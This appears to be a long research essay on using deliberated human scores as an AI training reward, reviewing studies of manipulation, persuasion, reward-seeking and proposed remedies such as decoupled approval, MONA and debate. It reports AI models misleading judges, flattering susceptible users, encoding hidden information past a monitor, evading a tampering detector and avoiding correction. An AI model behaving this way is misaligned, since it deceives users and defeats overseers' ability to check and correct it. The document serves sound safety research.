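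An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people runs into the same difficulty if, as in Carlsmith's example, their verdict depends on how it presents the question. In the farming case, it could ask whether people may cut short a healthy animal's life, or whether they may give an animal a good life that ends early. If it can predict that people will answer no to one and yes to the other, its choice of wording determines the verdict. Tossing a coin would take away its control but leave the verdict to chance. Showing people both wordings seems better, but the AI would still have to choose which to show first.

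### Persuasion and manipulation

If the answer has to enter the deliberation, a developer needs some way to distinguish acceptable ways of changing judges' minds from unacceptable ones. Researchers have proposed several tests:

- **Reasons.** *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) contrasts appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument with exploiting people's cognitive biases.
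- **Scrutiny.** According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny.
- **Openness.** The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues counts influence as persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it.
- **Endorsement.** Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to deliberate. It is manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

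An AI's answer might describe a pig's last minutes in accurate, graphic detail to judges who already know how slaughter works. The description gives them no new facts and works through their feelings, so it seems to fail the test of reasons. But graphic warnings about smoking do the same, and they aren't clearly manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that tests based on bypassing rationality miss peer pressure and charm, and wrongly include ordinary testimony, which people often accept without conscious reasoning. The description passes the test of openness because nothing about it is hidden. On Tarsney's test, the result depends on whether the judges would still endorse their new view after enough time to think. This seems the most sensible of the tests here, because a developer could go back to the judges later and check.

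An AI could also give an answer that contains only true statements about how contented pigs are on good farms, selected because it predicted that they would persuade this particular judge. This is like keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Each statement would hold up if checked, and the judge may reason well from what she has read. The test of openness gives no clear result, because she knows that every answer selects its facts but doesn't know how this one did. Under Tarsney's test, the answer is deceptive if she would have reached a different conclusion after also seeing the omitted facts.

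Tarsney's definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) objects that definitions like this one include simple, less dangerous cases. Berger reserves "strategic deception" for systems with states that work like believing a claim is false and wanting someone else to believe it. That distinction would help a developer judge whether a finished model is likely to deceive people in new situations. It matters less when designing a reward, because training reinforces a misleading answer whether or not the model meant to mislead.

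However, Tarsney's test is nearly the same as the training proposal, because what people would endorse with full information and enough time is roughly D under good conditions. The test can catch an answer that does well on F and badly on D. If the answer has distorted D itself, the developer needs to compare D with the result of another deliberation, whose judges also have to read the answer. Adding the facts that the AI left out would expose the selective answer about contented pigs. It would help much less in deciding whether the comparison with people bred for killing is an insight or a trick, because judges in the two deliberations could have the same facts and still disagree.

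## Experiments on AI influence over human judgment

Researchers can study AI influence without first agreeing on what counts as manipulation. They can use questions with known answers to check whether training a model to win approval makes its answers better or only more convincing. They can also measure how far a conversation with an AI moves people's opinions, and how much of the change remains months later.

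### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with ordinary RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People then judged whether the model was right. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

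The researchers used two reward models for the reading task: a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots' answers on a public website, and a specialized one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about passages like those in the task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because the judges checked programs in roughly the same way.

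| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specialized reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in judges' approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training with the specialized reward, the judges did worse than chance. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models.

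The specialized reward model is the closest of the three to the training proposal, because it learned from the evaluations of people who had no time limit. Training on predictions of their judgments still produced more convincing wrong answers. Perhaps the reward model mispredicted what readers with unlimited time would think of the new arguments, or perhaps those arguments would have fooled such readers too. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the final judges had only three minutes.

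The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. This is more encouraging, because it means people can get these questions right if they take long enough. Judges who went back to the passage might have seen through many of the arguments that fooled them in three minutes, although judges of a philosophical answer have no such passage to check.

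Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage users in harmful plans they were already keen on. In one version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave everyone else sensible advice.

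A little arithmetic shows why recognizing them matters. Suppose manipulation raises the score by g among a susceptible share s of judges and lowers it by c among the rest. The average score then changes by

sg − (1 − s)c, if the model manipulates everyone

sg, if it manipulates only the susceptible judges

With the invented figures s = 0.02, g = 5 and c = 1, the first is −0.88 and the second is +0.1. Training would therefore discourage the manipulation if every judge read the same answer, but reward it if the model could tell the judges apart and write to each separately. In this respect, a panel that reads one shared answer is safer than one where each judge has a private AI assistant.

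Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers also had the trained models write out their reasoning, and found it heavily distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. The written reasoning of a model trained to do philosophy could be just as unreliable a guide for its judges.

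No human users took part, and the researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that training can find such weaknesses where they exist, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

### Models that act on beliefs about their graders

Both experiments used models that are weak by current standards. Work from 2026 studies much stronger models and whether training teaches them to think about whoever is scoring them.

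A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves just like one that shares their aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy came to believe that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other came to believe the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, on a coding task, between finishing it and keeping a promise to be honest.

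If B is the share of cases in which a copy breaks its promise, the measure of reward-seeking is

B(grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty) − B(grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion)

A model that followed its leadership's wishes would score below zero. The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 points. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time in the first and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points. The tendency to side with the grader on harmless matters of style also grew on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the amount varied by task. Training a separate open model to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 points to 86.

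The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a course project on one model, but the o3 finding also comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear yet which kinds of training have this effect.

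*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a simplified mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The reason, as Højmark and colleagues also argue, is that working out what the grader will reward helps on almost any task. Training on philosophy would be very varied. Learning the panel's tastes would help a model with both the stopped clock and abortion, though little else it learns from the first would help with the second.

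A reward-seeking model trained on scores that people give after deliberation might write excellent philosophy when it expects a patient panel to score it. Its behaviour is harder to predict with a user who will never show the answer to a panel, because there is no score to seek. Testing the model with another patient panel wouldn't reveal this problem, and neither would lengthening the deliberation, because the model has learned to seek a high score and would still expect one.

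A model can also pick up habits that never earned it any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let T be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which a round of training multiplies the probability of that answer. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

Cov(w, T)

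where the covariance is over the answers the model gave before that round. Suppose half of a model's answers about ethics are well argued and half are poor, and that 40% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones compliment the reader on asking such a thoughtful question. The judges ignore the compliments. If training raises the share of good answers from 50% to 80%, compliments rise from 30% of answers to 36% without having affected a single score.

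In the paper's experiments on small language models, traits that correlated with high reward did spread in this way, even though the reward function never mentioned them, and traits that correlated with low reward declined. A trait that appeared in none of the model's answers couldn't spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers can use such methods to catch problems early. If answers that flatter the judges or rush past objections tend to get higher deliberated scores, the covariance will show it before the habit becomes widespread.

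### How much a conversation changes people's minds

The risk to judges depends partly on how persuasive AI systems can be. In the largest trial, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on a political issue. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about nine points.

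Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which makes the targeting in the Williams experiment look less alarming, at least for political opinions. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but differences in how developers had trained them mattered more. Models were most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence, and the number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how much people changed their opinions.

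The most persuasive models and instructions tended to be the least accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

One part of the trial is quite similar to the training proposal. The team trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, went further and used reinforcement learning, which made even small models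 significantly more persuasive in their test environments. A reward model for philosophy would predict judges' scores rather than changes of mind. But if judges give higher scores to answers that persuade them, the reward will favour persuasive answers even if the developer does not want that.

Other studies have compared AI systems with motivated people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI systems can be more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further.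 Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

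Judges with a week could look up many of those claims, but not whether a pig is worse off for dying early. An answer that lists thirty considerations on that question may seem strong to them simply because it is long.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 trial, among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In another experiment, compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. When people had a new chance to give about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

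These figures suggest the fading slows down. If opinions lost 60% of the effect every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% actually remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and issues. A judge who waits a week before scoring would probably retain more than 40% of the effect of one conversation. On a 10-point scale, 40% of 12.9 points out of 100 is about half a point, which is enough to decide many close comparisons.

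Most of the shift in opinion at America in One Room also faded, even though it followed balanced briefings. This suggests that a developer can't reliably tell manipulation from sound judgment by whether a change in opinion lasts.

### AI mediators in group discussion

An AI can also shape the judges' views by running their discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. A reward model predicts which statements the participants will endorse. The participants then criticize the leading draft, and the system revises it.

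According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and the system took account of dissenters instead of just siding with the majority. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as a comparison with human mediators in a large British study. The AI's lead was clear but not overwhelming, and it measures participants' preferences rather than the quality of the reasoning. A mediator that selects its drafts by predicted endorsement also optimizes for approval, much as ordinary RLHF does. If a developer used such a mediator to run a scoring panel, part of z would itself result from optimizing for something close to F.

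*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes critics' objections to the goal as well as the method. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own view of deliberation, because Habermas never held that discussion should be organized to end in agreement. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such technical solutions take the politics out of political problems.

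The first two objections apply to a scoring panel at least as strongly as to a citizens' assembly, since a compromise can hide a flaw that only one judge has noticed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" the machine looks for is what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which they need not deeply believe. A judge could therefore endorse the group's statement about painless slaughter without changing her own score, and it would then be a mistake for a developer to record the statement as her considered judgment.

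The same paper mentions a use better suited to scoring. The machine can produce a statement of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y", which sets the agenda for the next discussion. For the answer about eating animals, it might report that everyone accepts the comparison with people bred to be killed as a fair test of the argument, but that they disagree about whether a pig's lack of long-term plans answers it. The judges could then spend their time on that disagreement.

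A mediator also can't replace the briefing papers and experts of a deliberative poll. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. A mediator doesn't save participants much work either. *Habermolt* points out that an AI can combine the opinions of thousands of people, but each of them still has to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. Using them for training would replace people's considered judgments with predictions of those judgments, and the simulated citizens in earlier studies poorly predicted how real people change their minds.

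### From minutes to weeks

None of these experiments trained a model on judgments people reached after days of deliberation. Wen's judges had at most ten minutes, the political conversations typically took nine to fourteen minutes, and the o3 snapshots came from training with automated graders. Some of the results should carry over to longer deliberation better than others.

The judges' own mistakes in the Wen experiment are the problem that extra time is most likely to fix, at least where the judges can check the answer against a text. Extra time should barely affect a model's ability to exploit errors in a reward model, or its reward-seeking, because neither depends on how long people thought before giving the ratings the reward model learned from.

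The persuasion results are the hardest to extrapolate. In the trials, people talked to one partner who argued for one side, with no one else there to reply. Members of a deliberating group hear replies, and the puzzle experiments suggest that a good reply can defeat a bad argument even when most of the group believes it. (Experiments on AI debate test something similar with two opposing models.) On the other hand, a judge who consults an AI assistant every day for a week has many conversations with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

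A developer could settle some of this by repeating the Wen experiment with slower judges. Let A₀ and A₁ be the share of answers that judges approve before and after training, and let C₀ and C₁ be the share that are correct. The amount by which training has made answers more convincing without making them better is

(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

When judges had three to ten minutes per judgment, approval rose by 6 to 14 points but correctness hardly changed, so the gap between the two gains was about as large as the rise in approval. A new experiment would train one model on quick scores and another on deliberated ones, then have new judges deliberate for a week about both models' answers. If this gap were much smaller for the second model, that would show that considered judgments are a safer reward on questions with an answer key.

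The developer could run an inexpensive pilot by training a reward model on a few hundred deliberated scores (around 500 hours' work at the earlier estimate) and using it only to pick the best of a dozen answers, as in the 2025 persuasion trial. Errors planted in philosophical arguments could then serve in place of an answer key. But picking from a dozen answers tests the judges' weaknesses far less severely than full training does, so a bad result in the pilot would be more informative than a good one.

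## Proposed ways to keep the AI out of the deliberation

Some remedies for a model's influence over its judges change how training assigns credit for a score, and others change what the judges see and when.

A simple causal diagram shows what each remedy does. It has these arrows:

- **Answer → score.** The judges read the answer and assess it.
- **Answer → discussion → score.** The answer changes what the judges talk about, which changes the score.
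- **Other AI output → discussion.** AI-written briefing papers, AI assistants and the model's earlier answers also reach the judges.
- **Answer → judges' standards → later scores.** The answer changes the judges in a way that helps the model's later answers.

In the earlier example, answer A would score 0.60 and answer B 0.55 in an undisturbed deliberation, but B's framing diverts the discussion and raises B's score to 0.70. A remedy has to remove more than two-thirds of that 0.15 gain for A to score higher than B.

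### Decoupled approval

In ordinary training, a model receives a score for the action it takes, so an action that tampers with the scoring raises its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose that the model draw two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other.

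Let δ(k) be the score that action k should get, and let c(a) be the amount by which carrying out action a inflates the next score. Then

ordinary training: score of a = δ(a) + c(a)

decoupled approval: score of k = δ(k) + c(a)

Because a and k are independent, the average inflation is the same for every k. This means the scored action no longer causally affects the disturbance in its own score.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. They recorded its feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

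| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback from outside the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

With decoupled approval, the agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from doing so. But the approval came from a network already trained on the true reward, and no panel of philosophical judges is that reliable.

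Suppose the model publishes one answer while the panel scores another, and publishing B makes the panel more generous, adding 0.15 to whatever it scores next. If the model publishes A, the panel gives A 0.60 and B 0.55. If the model publishes B, the panel gives A 0.75 and B 0.70, so A still scores 0.05 higher.

B's framing, however, raises only B's score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They acknowledge that these actions violate the method's main assumption, but suspect the method may still work if the model rarely chooses them. For example, if publishing B adds 0.15 only to B's score, and the model publishes B with probability p, B's average score is 0.55 + 0.15p. A stays ahead only if p is below one third. If reading B is enough for the framing to work, decoupling doesn't help at all, because the panel has to read B to score it.

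Decoupling can also make the supervisor's job harder, since she has to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took. This matters less for essays, which judges can read whether or not the model publishes them.

### Path-specific objectives

Another approach lets the model's answer affect the discussion but gives the model no credit for that effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Training then rewards each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action.

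In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained on a path-specific objective gets no credit for clearing the path, so it goes the long way unless the person falls in by accident. It responds to changes in the delicate part but gains nothing by causing them.

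If the discussion is the delicate part, the reward becomes D(q, a; z₀) instead of D(q, a; z(a)). The answer's effect on the discussion then no longer changes the reward. A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.55, which is the right order.

z₀ is hard to find. The researchers suggest simulating a trusted default policy, predicting how the delicate part normally develops, or holding it at its starting value. They note that, beyond a single time step, one can't identify these effects from experiments alone. A panel can't read B and also hold the discussion it would have held without B. A developer could approximate this by recording one group's discussion of the question, then giving the recording to a second group that scores A and B without further discussion.

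The method also gives no credit for good influence. If the careful answer about farming improves the discussion by comparing pigs to people bred to be killed, that improvement does not increase its reward.

An AI can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had used. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Similarly, a model that has picked up B's style of opening from its training data may keep diverting discussions even if it gets no reward for doing so.

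Holding the judges' standards at their starting value can also give the AI a reason to avoid correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose reward function wrongly favours collecting rocks over diamonds. A user will correct the function if the agent visits them. If the agent judges the future by its current function and foresees that the correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function will always apply doesn't have this reason to avoid correction.

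*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a related method. The learner forecasts its training with and without each new piece of experience, scores both forecasts by its current standards, and rejects the experience if including it would lower the score. This reduced reward hacking in diverse environments while performance on the intended task kept improving. In philosophy, though, a learner might reject a verdict that showed its current standards to be wrong.

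### Myopic optimization with approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i of T, the two methods maximize

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

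The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. This removes the AI's incentive to raise its later scores by giving answers that change the judges' standards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and the researchers scored the program on those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests, so its poor programs scored well. Training with MONA lowered its scores on its own tests but produced programs that did better on tests the researchers had held back.

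In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the summaries alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

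The problem returned when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone. The training proposal could have the same problem, because a deliberated score is also partly an outcome, reflecting how the answer affected a week of discussion.

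*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up a third experiment, in which an agent could block a camera and score twice for a task it should have done once. In the published data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a simple model had learned. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These results are weak evidence about whether predicted approval is safe, because the runs were very short and mostly unrepeated, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat.

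MONA doesn't correct the order of A and B, because B's framing raises B's own score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy in individual replies for the same reason. MONA would help if the framing didn't raise B's score but made the panel more receptive, adding 0.15 to the score of the model's next answer. Ordinary training across both answers would then credit B with 0.70, while MONA would leave it at 0.55. A developer who rewards each answer only with its own score already has this protection.

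But MONA can't reward a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. The paper's example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at the time. MONA would also fail to reward an argument whose strength becomes clear only after days of thought, and recognizing such arguments is a large part of the reason to have people deliberate.

### Deliberating before reading the answer

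A developer can also change the procedure instead of the training method. Judges could discuss the question for a week, then read the answers and score them privately within an hour, so that the answers arrive too late to redirect the discussion. If B's framing works only through discussion, A would again score higher than B, as it should. If a single reading still produces a third of the framing's effect, A and B tie at 0.60.

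Under this proposal, the judges have little time to study the answers, so they may miss a flaw in a long argument or undervalue a good point that nobody raised during the week.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a stricter design for questions whose answers people can eventually check. Occasionally the system hides the AI's answer from everyone and later scores it automatically against what happened. Otherwise people read the answer, but the AI gets no reward. If E is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, then

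reward = E × S(F, o)

where S measures how well the prediction o matches the outcome F. The AI can't earn anything by influencing readers, because it earns a reward only when there are none. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, and the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design in a toy experiment on 26 invented companies, whose profits depended partly on published forecasts. A company that would earn 6 with no published forecast would earn 7.8 if the AI publicly predicted 6. The AI learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

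In philosophy, F could be the verdict of a panel that never reads the AI's answer. That would reward the AI for predicting the verdict, but it couldn't rank A and B as arguments. The AI would get no reward for an insight that the panel would never have reached by itself.

### Isolated panels and different orders

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests having one person interact with an AI and another evaluate its behaviour. A scoring panel could go further by excluding AI assistants and using briefing papers that people wrote without AI, so that other AI output doesn't influence the discussion. Advisory committees already check the briefings for deliberative polls for balance, but this doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote them.

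Isolating the judges from other AI-written material could change the result. In the earlier invented example, such material kept adding influence that the judges never noticed, and B would stay ahead however long they deliberated. Without that added influence, the distortion falls below 0.05 after just over three days, and A takes the lead. Isolation would be hard to enforce, since judges who go home each evening will read other things.

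Separate panels could also discuss the considerations in different orders, with disagreement between them lowering an answer's score. With two panels, one simple rule is to give each answer the lower of its two scores, which equals the average minus half the gap. Suppose a panel that starts with B's framing gives B 0.70, while a panel that first discusses whether death harms the animal gives it 0.57. Both give A 0.60. B would win on the average, 0.635 to 0.60, but A wins under this rule, 0.60 to 0.57. B would still win if its framing were just as persuasive when discussed later.

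The logistics are manageable, since the New Haven deliberative poll varied the order in which groups discussed two local issues. But the rule penalizes good answers that divide people. If the careful answer about farming gets 0.80 from one panel and 0.50 from the other, while the evasive one gets 0.55 from both, the evasive answer wins. A developer could instead discard any comparison where the panels disagree about which answer is better. That would stop training from rewarding B's framing in this example, but it wouldn't teach the model to prefer A.

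### Delayed audits

A developer could keep some judges out of training and have them read a sample of answers, then score the answers a month or more later. The developer would use these scores only to check the model.

The apple experiment shows why the audit should stay separate from the reward. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. When they penalized an agent with the detector during training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system.

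The delay may have to be long. If A's score stayed at 0.60 and the effect of B's framing faded as the AI's effects did in the persuasion trials, B would still lead with 0.61 after one month, but would fall to about 0.57 after five to ten months. The effects of good arguments can fade too, so a lower audit score is a reason to examine an answer more closely, not proof of manipulation.

The audit can be fairly small if both panels score the same answers. In the original example, training on steered scores increased the average gap between steered and undisturbed scores from 0.075 to about 0.132. If the auditors recover the undisturbed scores, and the difference between the panels' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across answers, then with about 55 answers audited from before training and 55 from after, the increase in the gap would be twice its standard error. At 1.7 person-hours per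 answer, the audit would take about 190 person-hours.

### The influence of the answer itself

Even if a developer used human-written briefings, isolated the panel and removed all credit for later effects, the judges would still have to read B's opening. An editor could delete the opening, but the panel would then score the edited version, and the editor would have decided which parts of B were framing and which were argument.

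B's framing works because the group barely discusses whether killing harms the animal. The judges could correct for this if another judge, or a second AI trained to look for such gaps, pointed out the omission before they scored the answer.

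## Theory of debate between AIs before a human judge

Debate rewards a second AI for finding such omissions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### The game

1. Two copies of a model, which papers on debate usually call Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
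3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the debaters have no reason to help each other.

After training, the model can give only its opening answer. A reward model can also learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates.

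The judge hears only one line of argument. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob might reply that an express service takes two weeks. If both are good at choosing the arguments most likely to win, this exchange is evidence of how the other lines of argument would have gone.

The method assumes that lying in this game is harder than exposing a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question and judge.

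### What an ideal judge could settle

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer when its memory is limited in the same way, with no limit on time.

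Each turn adds to what the judge can settle. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after her claim x and Bob's reply y. With perfect play, Alice wins this short debate exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In other words, she needs a claim that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further claims and replies.

Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes.

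*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to consult the transcript only about log n times, where n is the length of the question. Doubling the length therefore adds only a fixed number of checks.

These results assume a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human debates an analogy.

### A debate that ends in a checkable step

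A moral debate can narrow in a similar way if one side's argument contradicts itself. Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to kill a happy pig painlessly for food. Alice says it isn't. She argues that the farm did the pig a favour by creating it, because a good life is better for the pig than never existing. She also argues that death doesn't harm the pig, because it makes no sense to compare being alive with not existing.

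Bob replies that Alice's first reason makes the comparison that her second rules out. Alice says she only meant that the pig's life is good while it lasts. Bob then quotes her words, "better for the pig than never existing". The judge only has to decide whether those words compare being alive with not existing. They do, so Bob wins, and the judge needs no opinion about the value of a pig's life.

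Bob has shown only that Alice defended killing the pig badly, not that killing it is wrong. But an example from Cooper and colleagues shows that careful judges can agree closely about the quality of an argument. In it, someone claims to derive a moral obligation from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

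One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief. Another is that the moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second between 0.95 and 1. The language model Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the first critique, so a developer who used it as the judge might have rewarded the wrong debater.

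### A debate that ends in clashing intuitions

Suppose Alice instead argues that death harms only beings with plans for the future, and that pigs have none. Bob describes a man with severe amnesia who can't plan more than a few minutes ahead but enjoys every day. Alice says the man would lose nothing by dying painlessly in his sleep, though killing him would be wrong for other reasons, such as his family's grief. Bob says he would lose years of enjoyment.

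Alice and Bob agree about the facts and about what each view implies, and the judge has no smaller step to check. Each judge will side with the debater whose intuition they share. If 70% of judges share Bob's intuition, his answer wins 70% of the time, and training pushes both debaters to give it almost every time, even though the judges are divided.

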